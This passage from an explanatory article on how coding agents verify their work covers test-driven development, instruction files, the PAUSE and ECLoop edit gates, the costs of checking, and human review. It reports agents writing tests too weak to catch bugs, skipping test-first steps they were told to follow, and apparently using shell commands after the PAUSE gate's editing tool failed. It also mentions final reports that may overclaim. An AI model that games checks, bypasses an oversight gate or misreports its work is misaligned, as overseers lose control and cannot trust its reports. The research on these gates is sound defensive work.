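Judging by the trajectories, this seems to be because agents mostly copied the outward form of a technique. When told to use test-driven development, they wrote twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before writing much code, compared with none of 160 runs without the instruction. But many tests were too easy to pass. One Zstd feature splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, so code that mixed up the streams would still pass. Agents with tools for mathematical proof mostly proved things that were unlikely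 to be wrong. Agents told to compare independent implementations sometimes wrote the same bug into both.

Fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs, worked better when agents gave those inputs a realistic structure. Most agents sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid. In 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, the agent generated random inputs with a realistic structure, and half of those runs found real bugs.

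A skill that Luu had written in a couple of minutes scored highest. It told agents to list likely mistakes and alternative readings of the specification before they started, then to "come up with a check where the results differ", which is close to the definition of a check used here. But agents almost never followed its instruction to work out risky parts again in a fresh context, so it is unclear which part of the skill helped, if any did. In one run, the agent recognised that it might get the order of some bits backwards, derived the answer again and audited its code. It still got the order wrong, and its test didn't catch the error because the test data read the same in both directions.

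Luu cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking. The results come mainly from one task and one model, although 40 runs per condition on IMAP, an e-mail protocol, gave similar results. Because the agents were writing a new program, the experiment shows how they test their own work, but not whether an instruction would make an agent open `get_balance` before relying on it.

A more detailed prompt may help agents at least follow the procedure. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes agents that were told to work test-first but wrote the code first or never confirmed that the new test failed. The article's final prompt worked well enough for a small comparison, though no run followed the method perfectly.

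### Rules in instruction files

Many projects use a permanent instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, to ask coding agents to verify their work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) searched 22,854 popular projects and found such files in about a quarter of them. The most common specific rule was to verify work before declaring it done, which appeared in an estimated 49.7% of the projects with these files. The estimate is rough because models assigned the topics, and a human reviewer agreed with them on the general subject at most half the time.

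It is hard to tell from a finished change whether an agent obeyed such a rule. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to compare instructions with 6,541 changes that agents had made to real projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they almost never followed. Rules about building and running the program were often impossible to assess this way. They made up 8.8% of the clear, actionable instructions but only 2.9% of those that could leave evidence in the changed files. For example, running the linter leaves no trace in those files, although the agent's trajectory would show that it had been run.

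Instruction files lead agents to test more. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The agents generally followed the files, explored more and ran more tests. Instruction files of all kinds raised costs by more than 20% on average. The developers' own files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. Neither experiment tested the rules about verification separately, so a well-written verification rule might still help.

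A team can also enforce some rules with software. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in `AGENTS.md` into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

### Pausing before the first edit

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) interrupts the agent once, when it first tries to edit the project's source code. PAUSE blocks that edit and sends the problem report and the agent's trajectory so far to a second model, the planner. The planner writes a short plan that covers the likely cause of the problem, the code to change and how to change it. PAUSE adds the plan to the conversation, and the agent continues.

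In 500 runs of Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, the agent made its first source edit a median of 60% of the way through its actions. By then it had usually read code and tried to reproduce the bug, so the planner could use what it had found.

The table shows results for Qwen3-Coder with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. SWE-bench Multilingual is a similar benchmark with 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The last column comes from a separate audit, *Before the First Edit?* (Thupakula, 2026).

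| Scaffold and benchmark | Solved without PAUSE | Solved with PAUSE | Runs in which PAUSE stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Verified | 50.2% | 65.0% | 465 of 500 |
| SWE-agent, Multilingual | 28.3% | 43.0% | 289 of 300 |
| OpenHands, Verified | 45.4% | 62.2% | 486 of 500 |
| Pi, Verified | 37.0% | 43.0% | 261 of 500 |

Most of these large gains seem to come from the stronger model's plan, not from the pause. Patel and colleagues took 223 failed OpenHands runs, restored each to a point just before the first edit and let the agent continue. With no message, the agent solved 4.0% of the tasks. A prompt to reconsider its reasoning raised this to 5.8%, a plan from another copy of the same model to 5.4%, and a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol to 35.4%.

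The planner can't open files or run anything, so if the billing agent had seen `get_balance` only as a name in search results, the planner would have only the name too. A good planner might tell the agent to read the function, but PAUSE wouldn't stop the agent from editing without reading it.

### Does the guidance arrive in time?

PAUSE monitors requests to the scaffold's editing tool, but an agent can change a file in other ways. Thupakula examined the published trajectories to see how often this mattered. In Pi, 239 of the 500 runs never triggered a pause, yet 136 of those ended with a change to an existing Python file. In 128 of the 136, the agent had asked to edit one of the changed files and got an error message. The agents then seem to have used the shell instead. In 90 runs, a failed edit came before a shell command that appeared to write to the same file.

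Most of these commands can't be confirmed as the source of the change, because nobody recorded the state of the files after every action. Thupakula found firmer evidence in seven runs, where the agent printed the same part of a file just before and just after such a command, and the text differed.

PAUSE also missed successful edits in 22 SWE-agent runs, 19 of them on the testing tool pytest, apparently because of where the files were located. An unused list in the source of the *PAUSE* paper includes the folder `pytest/`, but pytest keeps the relevant code in `src/_pytest/`. If PAUSE used that list, it would have ignored the pytest edits.

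Thupakula also ran a small experiment that compared the project's files before and after every action. In all 15 runs that changed Python code, guidance arrived before the first change. But every change went through an editing tool, so the experiment didn't test the route that had caused trouble in Pi.

The overall gains still hold, because the figures for PAUSE already include the runs it missed. But Pi's smaller gain is a poor guide to how useful a plan is when it arrives. A team that installs any such gate should confirm that it also catches edits made through the shell.

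### Holding the edit until the agent has looked

A pause gives the agent advice, which it may ignore. Xu and colleagues built ECLoop to prevent premature commitment by making the agent gather specific evidence first. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the problem report and an outline of the project, then writes a list of conditions. One might be "before editing a function, look at the code that calls it".
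2. ECLoop matches each condition to actual code, using a map of which functions call which. Some conditions have to wait until the agent proposes an edit, because only then is it clear which function the agent wants to change. ECLoop drops any condition that it can't match.
3. As the agent works, ECLoop turns each command and its output into a record of what the agent viewed, searched, changed or ran. Fixed rules then decide which conditions the agent has met. The agent can't meet a condition by saying that it has looked.
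4. ECLoop adds the unmet conditions to the model's prompt, so the agent knows what is still missing.
5. When the agent tries to edit or submit, ECLoop looks up the conditions that apply to that action. If any remain unmet, it holds the action and tells the agent which ones.

The agent can read, search and run diagnostic commands freely throughout. In symbols, let *C* be the current set of conditions and *a* the action that the agent proposes. The missing evidence for that action is

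*U*(*a*) = {*φ* ∈ *C* : *φ* applies to *a* and sat(*φ*) = 0}

where sat(*φ*) is 1 if the trajectory meets condition *φ* and 0 if it does not. The action goes ahead when *U*(*a*) is empty. To avoid an endless standoff, ECLoop holds the same action at most three times. It then lets the action through and records which conditions the agent never met.

If the billing agent tried to add its guard to `charge` without having opened the code that calls it, ECLoop would hold the edit and name the callers. The agent might then find that one of them processes several charges for a customer at once, which would change how the guard should work. But ECLoop would require the agent to open `get_balance` only if the list of conditions also covered the functions that the new code uses. The developer's request doesn't mention `get_balance`, so the model writing the conditions could easily leave that condition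 out.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with two models and two scaffolds:

| Model and scaffold | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
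| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

The agents solved 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points more tasks and used slightly fewer tokens, even counting those spent writing the conditions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to holding back unsupported edits, which often lead to long, fruitless attempts to make them work. By contrast, asking the model to review and revise its finished patch up to three times lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

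With the full version of ECLoop, an agent using GPT-5-mini solved 68 of 100 tasks. Further tests changed one part of ECLoop at a time. Without the messages about missing evidence, the agent solved 63, and without updates to the record of what it had seen, it solved 59. It solved 58 when ECLoop still reported what was missing but no longer held the agent's edits, and also 58 when a plain-language summary replaced the structured conditions. With only 100 tasks, the smaller differences could be chance, but the results suggest that telling an agent what to look at is less effective than also refusing the edit until it has looked.

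ECLoop used the same model for the conditions and the coding, so unlike PAUSE, it did not need a stronger adviser. This may be because ECLoop sends the agent to find new evidence, while a planner of the same ability only rereads what the agent has already found. The two experiments are too different to settle this. For example, PAUSE compared planners only on runs that had already failed.

Using the same model for both jobs also has a drawback. If it overlooks a function's importance when editing, it may also fail to require inspecting that function. Vague problem reports would make the conditions worse, and the reports in SWE-bench Verified are clearer than many real ones. Xu and colleagues also point out that the agent can misread the evidence. Printing the body of `get_balance` would satisfy a condition to inspect it, even if the agent overlooked the 60-second limit.

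### What extra checking costs

Some additional checking isn't worth its cost. Hu and colleagues measured the cost of three repetitive habits: rereading code, writing nearly identical scripts, and rerunning tests on unchanged code. Together these accounted for 6.86% of the cost of a task in Claude Code and 21% to 23% in mini-swe-agent. Some of the difference comes from the tools. Claude Code's editing tool shows the agent the updated code, while a shell command may change a file without showing the result, so the agent reads the file again.

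Short guidelines that Hu and colleagues wrote about these specific wasteful habits cut costs by 7.88% to 41.73%. Guidelines that the agents produced from their own trajectories saved at most 22.32%. A tool meant to make code easier to find sometimes increased costs, by as much as 28.14%.

More general advice can be expensive. One skill in Luu's test explained how to use a testing library called Hegel and, with a reference document, ran to more than 20,000 tokens. Compared with simply telling agents to use Hegel, it raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at extra-high effort, and slightly fewer runs were correct. The agents wrote more tests, but not for the parts where bugs were likely. In the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, the instructions raised *c*, the cost of checking, but had little effect on *d*, the chance that a check exposes a mistake.

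An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent solves unaided, *r* the share of its failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *b* the share of its successes that the intervention breaks. The net change in the share of tasks solved is

(1 − *s*) × *r* − *s* × *b*

For MiniMax-M2.5 in mini-swe-agent, ECLoop recovered 33 of 121 failures and lost 9 of 379 successes, so *r* was about 27% and *b* about 2.4%. At those rates, the gains and losses would cancel out for an agent that already solved 92% of its tasks. An agent that solved 95% would lose about one percentage point overall.

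This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Some results change between runs of the same agent even without ECLoop, so a few of the nine losses may have had nothing to do with it. Both rates would probably also change with a stronger agent. But most of the evidence for gates comes from fairly weak agents, which had many failures that a gate could recover, so the best models of late 2026 may not gain as much.

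Bad guidance makes failure more likely. Patel and colleagues resumed 178 runs that had originally succeeded. With no plan, 10 of them failed, and the number was the same with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. With plans from a much smaller model, 26 failed.

### Can a person supply the check?

A developer who reviews an agent's work could catch a false assumption that the agent never checked. One proposal is to have people review short statements of what the code should do, because these are quicker to read than the code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 86 Python programmers.

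Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion that a model had written about its result, and had to decide whether each assertion was correct. One function returned the distinct values that two lists had in common, in order. A faulty assertion for it looked reasonable but counted repeated values. Given the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returned `[1]`, but the assertion required `[1, 1]`.

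Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If 10 of every 100 assertions were wrong, reviewers with these success rates would accept about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 10% before the review, and the reviewers would have rejected about 23 correct ones.

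Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Participants were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none. In a follow-up study, ten developers who thought aloud as they worked often compared the assertion with the function's documentation phrase by phrase, which may be why they missed errors in logic. A reviewer who reads an agent's summary next to its code could make the same mistake.

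Developers may also know less about code that a model wrote for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then did substantially worse on questions about their own code. Agent users who pasted in the task description as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though they may have been less engaged from the start.

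In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had each of 35 participants write one short Java method alone and another with a chat model. They then planted errors in both methods, such as a number that was off by one, and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants finished searching the method they had written alone 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in it.

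The tasks were small, and programmers do more of the work themselves with a chat model than with an agent. Both experiments also measured how well people understood code they had just helped to produce. A colleague who reviews an agent's change without having helped to produce it may understand it less well. In large projects, the reviewer will probably also follow the as-needed strategy and read little beyond the changed lines.

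In the billing service, the change is a single comparison with `get_balance(account)`. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines sees the same name that misled the agent, and the line looks right. The diff doesn't show the body of `get_balance` because the agent didn't edit it. The reviewer has to open the function to learn what it does, as the agent should have, but nothing in the diff suggests this.

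### What a reviewer should ask to see

Some projects already ask agents for evidence. Among the instruction files with rules about how to describe a proposed change, Zarzycki found that 27.2% require a test plan or proof of verification. "All tests pass" might satisfy such a rule, but it wouldn't help with `get_balance`. The studies described here suggest more specific requests:

- The tool call that printed the body of each existing function the new code depends on. The reviewer can then read the same lines instead of relying on a final report that may contain overclaims.
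- A test like `test_refuses_second_charge`, which would fail if the agent's belief about the existing code were false, together with the source of its expected result.
- The full output of the final test run, including how many tests ran. For a bug fix, the reviewer should also see the test fail on the old code for the reason the user reported.
- A list of what the agent relied on without checking. If the team uses a gate like ECLoop, the list should include any edit that the gate let through with conditions unmet.

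Reviewers can't ask for all of this about every function, so it makes sense to start with the beliefs that, if false, would change the edit, especially where a mistake would cost money or lose data. A reviewer who finds a fault should name the failing case, because in BOBA-Bench, messages that named the failing tests led to far more repairs than messages that said only that verification had failed.
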